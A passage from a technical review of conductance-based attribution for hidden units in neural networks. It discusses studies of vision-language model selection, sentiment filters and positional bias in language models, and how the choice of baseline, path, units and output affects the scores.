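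*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* looks for groups of units instead. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each list of contributions from a few recurring patterns, called modes. It then finds the mode that correlates most strongly with a class such as "panda". The mode reflects how the network uses its units, but its label, "panda", is based only on that correlation.

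### Choosing among 48 vision-language models

A vision-language model can classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". *Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* uses conductance to predict which of 48 such models will do best on a new dataset when the user has only a few unlabeled images from it.

Conductance needs an output to explain, and without labels there is no correct class whose score could serve. The study instead explains the length of the image embedding, the vector that the model computes from the picture. For each model, the procedure is:

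1. Compute the conductances in each block of the image network and average their absolute values, which gives a profile with one number per block.
2. Do this for one image from the new dataset and for 25 images from each of 20 other datasets, averaging the profiles within each dataset.
3. Compare the new dataset's profile v with each of the other profiles u, using

$$D = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\frac{|v_i - u_i|}{|v_i|}$$

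4. Predict the model's rank on the new dataset by averaging its known ranks on the other datasets, with more weight on those where D is small.

The weights α_i add up to one and are larger for blocks with high scores on the new dataset. The actual formula also has a small constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. The study treated each of 21 datasets in turn as the new one.

Its main result is a score of 0.707 on NDCG@5, which measures the quality of a top-five list. The best earlier method, SWAB, which compares text descriptions of the datasets, scored 0.616, and the paper reports a gain of 14.7 per cent. But this version of NDCG@5 counts only models that appear in both the predicted and the true top five, so a list with just two of the five best models would get a perfect score if those two were in the right order. On the standard version, which is in an appendix, the scores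 were 0.833 and 0.828, a gain of less than 1 per cent.

The method picked the single best model for ten of 21 datasets (47.6 per cent), somewhat more often than SWAB, which did so for eight (38.1 per cent).

The study also checked whether datasets with similar profiles have similar accuracy. For five models, it compared the distance between each pair of datasets' profiles with the difference in the model's accuracy on them. The rank correlations ranged from 0.011 to 0.131. They were higher than those for text descriptions, which ranged from −0.127 to 0.026, but even the largest is weak. With 21 datasets there are 210 pairs, and a correlation of 0.131 would be only borderline evidence of a relationship even if the pairs were independent. The evidence is weaker than that because each dataset appears in 20 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent.

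The choice of output may be one reason. Models of this kind normally compare the directions of image and text embeddings and ignore their lengths, so a block could contribute heavily to the length without affecting classification. The paper says it uses the length only to obtain a profile, not as a stand-in for accuracy. The profile also depends on the absolute values, because each block's signed scores would add up to the same total if nothing bypassed the blocks.

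Computing the profiles for one new image took about 11.2 hours across the 48 models. Testing all the models on five labelled images took 2.7 hours, so the method is most useful when labels are hard to get.

These results show at most that conductance profiles correlate with how models perform on different tasks. They don't show whether the high-scoring blocks matter to accuracy or what any block represents.

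### Filters for glare, red regions and particular classes

To find out what individual filters respond to, Dhamdhere and colleagues looked at photographs scaled by per-input conductance. Some filters had high conductance on images with different labels. One filter in mixed3a, the earliest of the nine layers they studied, highlighted glare in two photographs. Another, in mixed4c, a middle layer, highlighted red regions in two other photographs.

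The high conductances are direct evidence that these filters contributed to the predictions on those photographs. The evidence for the labels "glare" and "red" is much weaker, because it consists of two published examples per filter. Glare is bright and often has sharp edges, so the "glare" filter might be responding to brightness or edges instead. Recolouring the red regions, or adding glare to photographs that have none, would test the labels directly.

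In the feature-selection test, a filter that scored highly for meerkats also had high conductance on a photograph of a titi, a small South American monkey, and a filter chosen for cheeseburgers had high conductance on one of a bagel. Neither photograph was among the images used to choose the filters, so the filters evidently contribute to more than one class.

In the conference version, Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest that the meerkat filter responds to the animals' eyes and the cheeseburger filter to a bread-like surface. Both suggestions are plausible, but a filter for small furry faces would fit the meerkat and the titi just as well. One way to test the eye explanation would be to cover the eyes and see whether the filter's conductance falls.

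Dhamdhere and colleagues hoped that people could label every filter by hand and turn the scores into sentences. An explanation might then state that half of a prediction was due to shape and about 20 per cent to glare. Completeness makes such percentages possible within a layer, but negative scores make them harder to interpret. If the output rose by 10 and one filter contributed 15 while another contributed −5, the first would account for 150 per cent of the prediction. The explanation would also depend on the accuracy of the labels.

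### Filters for sentiment and negation

Dhamdhere and colleagues recorded the sign of every filter's conductance in the sentiment network from their ablation tests, using about 4,000 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and treating values within 0.01 of zero as zero. Very few of the 256 filters had positive conductance on some sentences and negative on others. They described this as a division of labour, in which almost every filter captures either positive or negative sentiment.

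The sign of a filter's conductance shows which way the filter pushes the output, and it rarely changes from one sentence to the next. This consistency doesn't show that the filter detects positive or negative language. A ReLU filter's activation can't fall below zero, so it usually rises between the baseline and the sentence, and the filter's conductance tends to have the same sign as the output's slope with respect to that activation. That slope may seldom change sign between sentences, because only one layer of ten neurons lies between the filters and the logit. An untrained network with the same design might therefore show a similar division between positive and negative filters, although its filters would have learned nothing about sentiment.

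The work on negation used conductance to go from a phrase to the filters that process it, and then to other sentences:

1. Run the network on "this is not good" and find the filters with high conductance.
2. Keep those whose per-input conductance comes mainly from the words "not good". Three filters met this condition.
3. Run the network on the 4,000 sentences and list those on which any of the three filters has high conductance.

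Dhamdhere and colleagues describe the filters as capturing negation and diminishing, with "some stray errors". Of the eight sentences they print, three contain "not" and a fourth contains "barely". Others contain a softening phrase, such as "mildly amusing". At least one, about a criminal romp that keeps viewers guessing, has no negation.

The same procedure for "not bad" gave a cleaner list. Nine of its ten sentences contain a negative word such as "never", "no" or "can't", and several deny a fault, as in "never boring" and "never lethargic". Dhamdhere and colleagues note in the conference version that the filters for "not bad" differed from those for "not good". They concluded that the network understands negation and has filters dedicated to it.

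The lists support only the narrower conclusion that these filters matter to the output on the printed sentences and that their high scores tend to coincide with negative words. A filter that simply responds to the word "never" could produce much of the "not bad" list. To show that a filter represents negation, one would have to compare "never boring" with "boring" and with "never exciting", and check that the filter responds to the combination. It would also help to know how many sentences with "not" or "never" had low conductance for these filters, but Dhamdhere and colleagues don't report this.

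Each of the network's filters covers only three to six consecutive words, so a single filter can't connect "not" with an adjective ten words later.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also proposed using this procedure to collect rules for a rule-based system. An analyst would start from one example of a rule, find the filters responsible, and extract phrases with high conductance from a large body of text. Someone would have to check the phrases by hand, since the "not good" list included stray sentences.

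### Attributing part of an image to hidden units

The glare and negation examples start from a unit and look for the part of the input that it uses. Lundstrom and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They chose a part of an image, S, and asked which hidden units were responsible for its contribution to the output. Their score for a unit y is the sum of its per-input conductances over the pixels in S:

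$$\mathrm{Cond}_S^{\,y}(x) = \sum_{i \in S}(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

If S is the whole image, the unit's score is its ordinary conductance. For a smaller patch, the scores of all the units in the layer add up to the patch's total IG attribution, as long as no connections bypass the layer.

A unit can rank very differently under the two scores. In the linear network used earlier, y₂ has a conductance of zero, but it is the more important unit for a patch that contains only x₁.

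Computing the formula directly is as slow as computing per-input conductances, but Lundstrom and colleagues found a shortcut similar to the one by Shrikumar and colleagues. Let d be a list with one entry per pixel, equal to the pixel's change from the baseline if it belongs to the patch and zero otherwise. Write ‖d‖ for the length of d, and d̂ for d divided by its length. Then

$$\mathrm{Cond}_S^{\,y}(x) \approx \|d\|\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F(x^{(k)})}{\partial y}\Big(y\big(x^{(k)} + \tfrac{1}{n}\hat d\big) - y\big(x^{(k)}\big)\Big)$$

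At each of the n points on the line, the algorithm slightly changes only the pixels in the patch and records how much each unit's activation changes. It multiplies each unit's change by the output's gradient with respect to that unit. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass per point, however many units the layer has. To check accuracy, the analyst can also compute scores for the rest of the image. Each unit's two scores should add up to its conductance.

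Lundstrom and colleagues tried the method on a photograph of two traffic lights, using ResNet-152. The network's confidence in its label was 0.9809, and most of the IG attribution fell on or around the right-hand light. They drew a box around that light, ranked the units in a convolutional layer by their scores for the box, and set the top 1 per cent to zero. For comparison, they did the same with the top 1 per cent by ordinary conductance.

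| units set to zero | confidence | where the IG attribution fell |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9809 | mostly on the right-hand light |
| top 1% by score for the right-hand light | 0.9958 | on the left-hand light |
| top 1% by conductance | 0.9391 | scattered over a broad region |

When units were removed in order of patch score, the total attribution stayed negative inside the box and positive outside it, and confidence remained high until about half of the units were gone. When units were removed in order of conductance, confidence soon dropped and the attributions inside and outside the box both moved towards zero.

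This is an intervention, so it shows that the selected units carried the contribution of the right-hand light. It also shows that the network could recognise a traffic light without them, because the other light was enough. A high patch score therefore identifies how part of an image affected the output, even when the network would make the same prediction without that part.

The experiment shows less about what the units represent. Each unit in a convolutional layer responds to a limited area of the image, so many of the highest-scoring units may be those that respond to the area around the right-hand light. Setting them to zero would then have much the same effect as covering the light with a black square, whatever features they detect. Comparing the two effects would show whether the ranking provides any information beyond the light's location.

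### Word position in language models

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, used layer conductance to study whether language models favour words at particular positions. They measured conductance for the logit of the next token, with zero embeddings as the baseline. In each layer, they summed the conductances of all the dimensions of each token's vector, combined tokens from the same word, and scaled the scores to sum to one. Their results therefore describe positions in a layer, not single units.

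They tested GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B on eight texts: two spoken stories, three Wikipedia articles and three scientific documents. Some words are more common at the start of a sentence, so differences between words could have affected a comparison of positions in whole sentences. To avoid this, they moved a ten-word window through each text one word at a time, so that every word they analysed appeared once at each position in the window.

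In the early layers, the last two of the ten positions received about 30 to 40 per cent of the total score, compared with the 20 per cent they would have received from an even division. Their share rose steadily with depth in all four models, and in the final layer almost all of the score went to the word just before the prediction. The first two positions also scored slightly higher than an even share in early layers. They received more than 25 per cent there in Llama-3 and GPT-Neo, and consistently less in Phi-2. This effect was weaker and mostly faded with depth.

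The pattern hardly depended on the text. Profiles from different texts correlated above 0.99 in every layer, even when one text was a story with its words in random order. Rahimi and colleagues concluded that the pattern comes from the model, not from the meaning or grammar of the input. They found similar results with 50-word windows on the two stories.

The correlation is better evidence in early layers than in late ones. Once a single position has most of the score, two ten-point profiles will correlate almost perfectly even if they differ at the other nine.

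Rahimi and colleagues also found that function words, such as determiners and prepositions, had a larger share of their scores at recent positions than content words, such as nouns and verbs, through most of the network. Content words had a larger share at early positions. To check that this wasn't chance, they shuffled the word types 1,000 times and recalculated the difference for each layer. They suggest that function words serve as local connectors while content words provide longer-range context. The test establishes the correlation with word type but not this explanation for it.

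The architecture forces part of the steady rise in the last position's share. These models compute the next-token logit from the final layer's vector at the last position alone, so every other position in that layer must have zero conductance, whatever the model has learned. By then, attention has copied information from earlier words into the last position's vector. A high score for that vector in a late layer can therefore reflect a word at the start of the window.

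The profiles are good evidence of where each layer holds the information that affects the prediction. They are weaker evidence that the model relies more on recent words. Input attributions from IG would measure that reliance more directly. Running the same analysis on untrained copies of the four models would show how much of the pattern comes from training.

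## How the scores change with the baseline, the path and the choice of units

Rahimi and colleagues had to choose a baseline, an output and a way of grouping units before they could measure positional bias. Other researchers choose differently, and each choice can change which units look important. Most measurements of these effects come from studies of attributions to inputs, so applying them to hidden units requires a separate argument.

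### The baseline

Take the two-unit network again, with h₁ = 2x, h₂ = ReLU(2x − 1) and F = min(h₁ + h₂, 2). Keep the input at x = 1 and move only the baseline:

| baseline | change in F | conductance of h₁ | conductance of h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| x = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x = 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a baseline of x = 0, h₁ contributes three times as much as h₂. Starting at x = 0.5 leaves out the stretch where only h₁ was rising, so the two units contribute equally. At x = 0.75 the output has already reached its cap, so starting there gives both units a score of zero. All three results are correct, because each measures the change from a different starting point. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts this dependence as an advantage of explicit baselines, since they make clear which question is being answered. It also warns that an average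 state, a common baseline in that field, may never occur in reality.

This network shows why evidence about inputs doesn't automatically apply to hidden units. Since x is the only input, IG attributes the whole change to it whatever the baseline, yet h₁'s share falls from 75 to 50 per cent when the baseline moves from 0 to 0.5. Input scores can also change while a hidden unit's conductance stays the same. If a single hidden unit computes x₁·x₂ and the output copies it, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) for the input (1, 1) changes how IG divides the credit between the inputs, as shown earlier, but the unit's conductance is 1 with either baseline.

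Per-input conductances are more closely tied to the input attributions. When nothing bypasses the layer, a feature's conductances across the layer's units add up to its IG attribution, so at least one of them must change whenever the attribution does.

The baseline can have a large effect on the scores for inputs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested three methods on 500 ImageNet pictures with ResNet18, using a measure called DiffID. DiffID is higher when adding the top-ranked pixels quickly restores the prediction and deleting them quickly destroys it.

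| method | all-zero image | average colour | blurred copy of the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG, a path that adapts to the model | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG, a path from coarse to fine detail | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Switching to a blurred baseline nearly doubled IG's score and brought it close to Spectral IG's. Much of the new path's advantage therefore depends on comparing the two methods with an all-zero baseline. DiffID also has a baseline problem, since the tester must choose what replaces a deleted pixel. Sarpong and Commey list this as the main limitation of insertion and deletion tests.

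*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) found less dependence on the baseline's colour in its own variant of IG. On four of its measures, scores from solid-colour baselines stayed within 0.7 per cent of their average on one image model, EVA-02, and within 4 per cent on another, ResNet101. A baseline of uniform noise, by contrast, reduced the overlap between the highlighted region and the object by 31 per cent on EVA-02 but gave the best overlap of any baseline on ResNet101, so a baseline that works well for one network may be a poor choice for another.

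The choice of baseline can matter less for text. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compared four baselines by removing the highest-scoring words, or keeping only those words, and measuring the prediction. All four gave very similar results. This doesn't show that the same words scored highest under each baseline, because two different sets of words can be equally useful to a classifier.

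The attributions themselves can change a great deal with the baseline. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, review studies of brain scans, geoscience data and ImageNet pictures in which different baselines all led to different attributions. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which switching IG from a zero baseline to an average baseline could flip the sign of most features' attributions.

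There is much less evidence on how the baseline affects conductance scores. The study of the search model MonoBERT compared four baselines but chose among them by the model's output, not by how the neuron scores changed. *Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* used Captum's default baseline of zeros for all 48 models and tried no other.

### The path between baseline and input

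Suppose that y₁ rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first half of the path and returns to 0 over the second half, while y₂ = t rises from 0 to 1. Let F = y₁·y₂. The output is zero at both ends, but the conductances are not:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,y_1} = \int_0^{1/2} t\cdot 2\,dt - \int_{1/2}^{1} t\cdot 2\,dt = \tfrac14 - \tfrac34 = -\tfrac12, \qquad \mathrm{Cond}^{\,y_2} = \int_0^1 y_1\,dt = \tfrac12$$

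The fall in y₁ lowers the output more than its rise raised it, because y₂ is larger by then. At the input, y₁ is back at its baseline value, so ablating it doesn't change the output.

In an image network, y₁ might be a unit that responds to dim pictures. It would be inactive on both the black baseline and the photograph, and active only on the half-dark versions in between. Its score of −0.5 is accurate for the path, but doesn't show how the network handles the photograph. If the analyst had started from a blurred copy and gradually sharpened it, y₁ might never have become active, and both scores would be zero.

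Leino and colleagues' concern about inputs unlike a network's data applies to these half-dark pictures. It affects conductance as well as IG, because both methods run the network on the same interpolated inputs. Morasso and colleagues argue from toy examples that when the baseline is far from the data, attributions mostly reflect the distance between the two, so samples from different classes get similar attributions. Their argument is about inputs and may not hold for hidden units, because a unit's activation needn't grow with the distance the input has moved.

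### Noisy gradients along the path

Integrating over many points averages out some of the noise in the gradients, but not always. Consider two hidden units and an output with a tiny ripple:

$$F = y_1 + 0.01\,\sin\big(1000\,(y_1 - y_2)\big)$$

The ripple never changes the output by more than 0.01. If both units rise together from 0 to 1, their difference stays at zero and the ripple contributes nothing to F. But along this path the ripple's slope is 10 with respect to y₁ and −10 with respect to y₂, so the conductances are 11 and −10, even though the output rises by only 1.

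If y₂ rises only to 0.99, the conductances become about 0.46 and 0.54. The scores were exact in both cases, so more integration steps wouldn't change them. The function is contrived, but it shows that steep gradients in a direction the path never takes can dominate the scores even when the total looks reasonable.

Sarpong and Commey report that gradients look more like white noise as networks get deeper. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues cite evidence that IG is noisy on deep models. They tried RelP, which treats the attention weights and some other nonlinear factors as constants during the backward pass. It also halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities, so that the scores still add up from layer to layer. With one backward pass, RelP outperformed ten-step IG in almost every setting they tested.

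This is evidence about hidden units, though the IG score in the comparison was computed by moving activations in a straight line instead of along the induced path. RelP also does more than reduce noise, so its success doesn't show how much of IG's error was noise. RelP's scores come from a simplified model, so analysts need to check them against the original one, as Arora and colleagues did.

### The choice of units

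Conductance doesn't change when someone re-encodes each unit separately, for example by storing its square. Mixing units is different. Replace h₁ and h₂ with their scaled sum and difference:

$$s = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad d = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad F = \min(\sqrt2\,s,\ 2)$$

The network computes the same function of x, but with the baseline x = 0, the conductances are now 2 for s and 0 for d, instead of 1.5 and 0.5. Other mixtures of the two activations give different scores, though the total is always 2. For example, rotating the activations by about 32 degrees instead of 45 gives scores of 2.12 and −0.12.

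Ranking neurons by conductance can miss an important feature if the network spreads it over many neurons. Suppose the network stores a feature with a conductance of 10 evenly across 100 neurons, so that each neuron gets 0.1. A single neuron that stores a lesser feature with a conductance of 1 would rank above all 100.

One reason to prefer neurons to arbitrary mixtures of them is that a nonlinear function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons. Arora and colleagues call this a "privileged basis". No such function acts separately on each output of a feed-forward block. The outputs are weighted sums of the block's neurons, so their conductances have the same total as the neurons' conductances, but that total can be spread very differently across the two sets of units.

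To measure the difference, Arora and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B choose between verb forms, such as "are" and "is" after "The parents". They scored units on 300 pairs of sentences per task, kept the highest-scoring ones as a circuit, fixed the rest at their average activations, and tested the result on 40 other pairs. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the block's outputs, because the relevant signal is concentrated in fewer neurons and spread across more of the outputs. The study scored units with straight-line IG, but this difference in concentration would affect conductance in the same way.

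Researchers can also train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations and score its learned features, each of which may combine many neurons. When Arora and colleagues scored units with IG, these features gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons did. With RelP, the gap closed, and about 200 neurons reproduced the model's choices almost perfectly. So part of the features' apparent advantage came from the scoring method.

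The advantage of neurons over block outputs also didn't depend on a matched baseline. Arora and colleagues report the same findings with zero activations as the baseline instead of activations from a matched sentence. All these tasks concern subject–verb agreement in simple template sentences, so they don't show that a few neurons would be enough for more complicated behaviour.

Using learned features as the units requires training an autoencoder for each layer, and the features never reconstruct the activations exactly. For conductance, the reconstruction error acts like a connection that bypasses the layer, so the features' scores add up to the full change in output only if the analyst also scores the error.

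### Grouping and signs

After scoring individual units, analysts usually combine them into filters, tokens or blocks. Suppose the output rises by 2 and a layer has two filters with two units each:

| | unit conductances | sum | sum of absolute values | average absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| filter A | 4, −3 | 1 | 7 | 3.5 |
| filter B | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| both filters | | 2 | 8 | |

The sums make the filters look equally important, although A's units have much larger effects that mostly cancel. Taking absolute values before summing shows these effects, but the scores then add up to 8 instead of 2, so they no longer divide up the output. Taking the absolute value after summing each filter would give 1 and 1, which hides the cancellation again.

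Averages also depend on the number of units in the group. If filter A had two more units that never contributed, its average would fall from 3.5 to 1.75, while both its sums would stay the same. *Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* averages absolute values over each block, so a block with many inactive units can score low even if a few units matter a great deal.

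Taking absolute values also discards the direction of an effect. Morasso and colleagues note that this is common practice for input attributions and give a medical example. If a classifier separates healthy people from Alzheimer's patients, a doctor would want to know whether a larger hippocampus counts towards "healthy" or "diseased". Similarly, a hidden filter that supports a class can have the same absolute score as one that opposes it.

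Scaling the scores to add up to one, as Rahimi and colleagues did for token positions, makes layers easier to compare, but it can inflate the scores when they have different signs. For example, scores of 3 and −2.9 add up to 0.1, so they would become 30 and −29.

### The output being explained

Suppose a classifier has two classes, A and B, and three hidden units. Their logits are

$$z_A = y_1 + y_2 + y_3, \qquad z_B = y_3$$

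As the input moves from the baseline, y₁ rises from 0 to 4 in the first half of the path, y₂ rises from 0 to 4 in the second half, and y₃ rises from 0 to 4 over the whole path.

| output | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logit of A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| logit of A minus logit of B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| probability of A | 0.482 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.500 |

The unit y₃ gets a third of the credit for A's logit but none for the choice between the classes, because it raises both logits equally. The unit y₂ gets almost no credit for the probability of A, because y₁ has already raised that probability from 0.5 to 0.98 by halfway along the path, leaving little to gain.

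A difference between two logits is the best choice for explaining why the network preferred one answer to another, as in the tests with "are" and "is", because the subtraction cancels the effect of units that make any verb more likely. A probability is suitable for explaining the network's reported confidence, but the credit each unit gets then depends heavily on which units rise first.

Convenience often determines which output researchers explain. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* explains the top logit because scoring every logit separately would produce an unmanageable array of inputs, neurons and outputs. Contributions to the top logit were enough to reconstruct the network's outputs accurately. The study's code can also explain the sum of several top logits or the entropy of the output, which measures uncertainty. A unit that increases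 the network's uncertainty between two classes could score highly for entropy and close to zero for the top logit.

Conductances also have the same units as the output, so their size depends on the output's scale. In the study comparing vision-language models, the output is the embedding length, which averages about 20 in one model and 0.1 in another. Raw block scores from those models aren't comparable, so the study uses relative differences.

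### Tests with randomised weights

A score should depend on what the network has learned. One test replaces the trained weights with random ones and checks whether the attributions change. Another trains the network on shuffled labels and makes the same check. According to Sarpong and Commey, IG passes both tests, but an older method called guided backpropagation fails both. They stress that passing is necessary but not sufficient, since attributions can change with the weights and still be useless.

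These results concern attributions to inputs, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) shows that results for hidden units can differ. It separates the final map over pixels from the calculation that runs back through the network, and finds that the map can fail the test even when the calculation passes, because the sensitivity disappears when the method projects its results onto the pixels. The paper adds that such a map is still unsuitable for finding faults in a model.

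IG passing the test therefore doesn't show that conductance would. Randomising the layers below a unit changes what the unit computes, so comparing its scores before and after makes little sense. A better test for conductance randomises only the layers above, which leaves the activations unchanged. For example, suppose this changes the weight on h₂ from 1 to −1, so that F = min(h₁ − h₂, 2). From x = 0 to x = 1, the conductances change from 1.5 and 0.5 to 2 and −1. The activations are still 2 and 1. Activation as a score can never pass this test, because it doesn't depend on the layers above. Conductance normally changes because it includes the gradient of the output with respect to the unit, which does depend on them. How much the rankings change in a large trained network has to be measured by experiment.

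### What a complete and linear score can't predict

Let y be a hidden unit that rises from 0 to 1, and compare two networks above it:

$$F_a = y, \qquad F_b = \min(3y,\ 2 - y)$$

The outputs of F_a and F_b both rise from 0 to 1, so any complete score gives y a value of 1 in both. But at y = 1, a small increase in y would raise F_a and lower F_b, so we can't tell from the score whether the output would rise or fall.

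The example illustrates a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that a complete and linear score may do no better than guessing. *Matryoshka Attribution*, by Arora and colleagues, cites this theorem. Conductance is complete and linear with respect to the network above the layer, so the example applies as directly to hidden units as to inputs.

The theorem describes what can happen across a broad class of functions. It doesn't imply that conductance is uninformative in a particular trained network, and the ablation experiments described earlier found substantial correlations. The theorem also concerns small changes near the input. In the example, returning y all the way to its baseline lowers both outputs by 1, as the score of 1 correctly predicts.

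Sarpong and Commey interpret the theorem more broadly, as explaining why attribution methods inevitably disagree. They cite a comparison of six input attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that such disagreement reveals something about the model only if the methods share a baseline, a path and the other choices.

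Learned masks are instead optimised directly for the task, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. They require training, which took 5,000 steps in the tests on individual neurons and learned features. They produce one ranking for a whole set of examples and don't show how the output on a single input divides among the units.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most common way to reduce dependence on the baseline is to average the scores over several baselines. In the two-unit network, the average over the baselines 0, 0.5 and 0.75 is 2/3 for h₁ and 1/3 for h₂. These add up to 1, the difference between the output at the input (2) and the average output at the baselines (1). Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the axioms for a single baseline have counterparts for such averages. The average is less sensitive to any one baseline, but it combines comparisons with three different baselines,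 and the analyst still has to choose which ones to include.

With a black baseline, the blackbird's black pixels always get zero attribution, so it helps to average the attributions from a black and a white baseline. Per-input conductances have the same problem, because they are also multiplied by the pixel's change from the baseline. Total conductances don't necessarily have it, because a unit that responds to the bird's outline can change along the path as the background brightens.

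Expected gradients, a widely used version of averaging, draws its baselines from real data. Using all the steps for every baseline multiplies the number of backward passes, so with 50 steps and 100 baselines, a single input needs 5,000 instead of 50. Sampling one random point on each line takes less computation but gives noisier scores, and for conductance it would also require each activation's rate of change at that point.

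*Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) uses six baselines by default: black, white, the picture's median colour, the average colour of its corners, and two of random noise. It gives more weight to baselines that score better on a measure of fitness. *FRInGe* (2026) describes further proposals that construct a set of baselines to approximate Shapley values. Both papers are about attribution to inputs. Averaging over baselines works equally well for conductance, but a weighting that improves pixel attributions might not improve a ranking of hidden units.

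Morasso and colleagues instead look for one good baseline per input. They argue that a neutral input must lie on the decision boundary, where the network has no preference between classes. Their algorithm samples points on the boundary and picks the best one for the input by a fixed criterion. If the two-unit network chose a class by whether F exceeds 1, the boundary would be at x = 0.5 and each unit's conductance would be 0.5. Morasso and colleagues tested the idea only on synthetic data. The method requires a separate search for every input. Because the baseline differs between inputs, conductances averaged over a class no longer describe changes from a common starting point.

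Analysts can also change the path. The shortcut by Shrikumar and colleagues needs only activations and gradients at successive points, so it works for any path from baseline to input and still gives complete scores. Guided IG uses a path that avoids noisy gradients, and another method uses one that gradually removes blur. According to Sarpong and Commey's comparison, neither keeps IG's symmetry property, and Guided IG can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function.

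### What a conductance study should report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies. They wrote it for inputs and explicitly leave circuits inside networks out of scope, so a study of hidden units has to report a few more things. Adapted to conductance, the list might look like this:

| checklist item | what to state for conductance |
|---|---|
| model and output | the network, and whether F is a logit, a probability or a difference |
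| features and grouping | the layer, whether its input or output, neurons or learned features, and how scores are added, signed or scaled |
| baseline | the reference input or inputs, and F at each |
| meaning of absence | what value replaces a unit in any ablation |
| path | the route from baseline to input, and the number and placement of steps |
| axioms | whether anything bypasses the layer, and whether the final scores are still complete |
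| approximation | the convergence gap, and random seeds if there is any sampling |
| randomisation test | how scores change when the layers above have random weights |
| faithfulness and stability | an ablation test, and the effect of small changes to the input |
| known failures | for example, cancellation within groups or unusual inputs along the path |

Most of these items take a sentence each to report, but the tests near the end of the list need extra runs of the model. Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

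To learn how much the result depends on a zero baseline, the analyst has to score the units again from a second reasonable baseline and compare the two rankings. The second scoring doubles the compute. Stating that the baseline was zero lets others repeat the calculation, but it doesn't show them how much the baseline matters.
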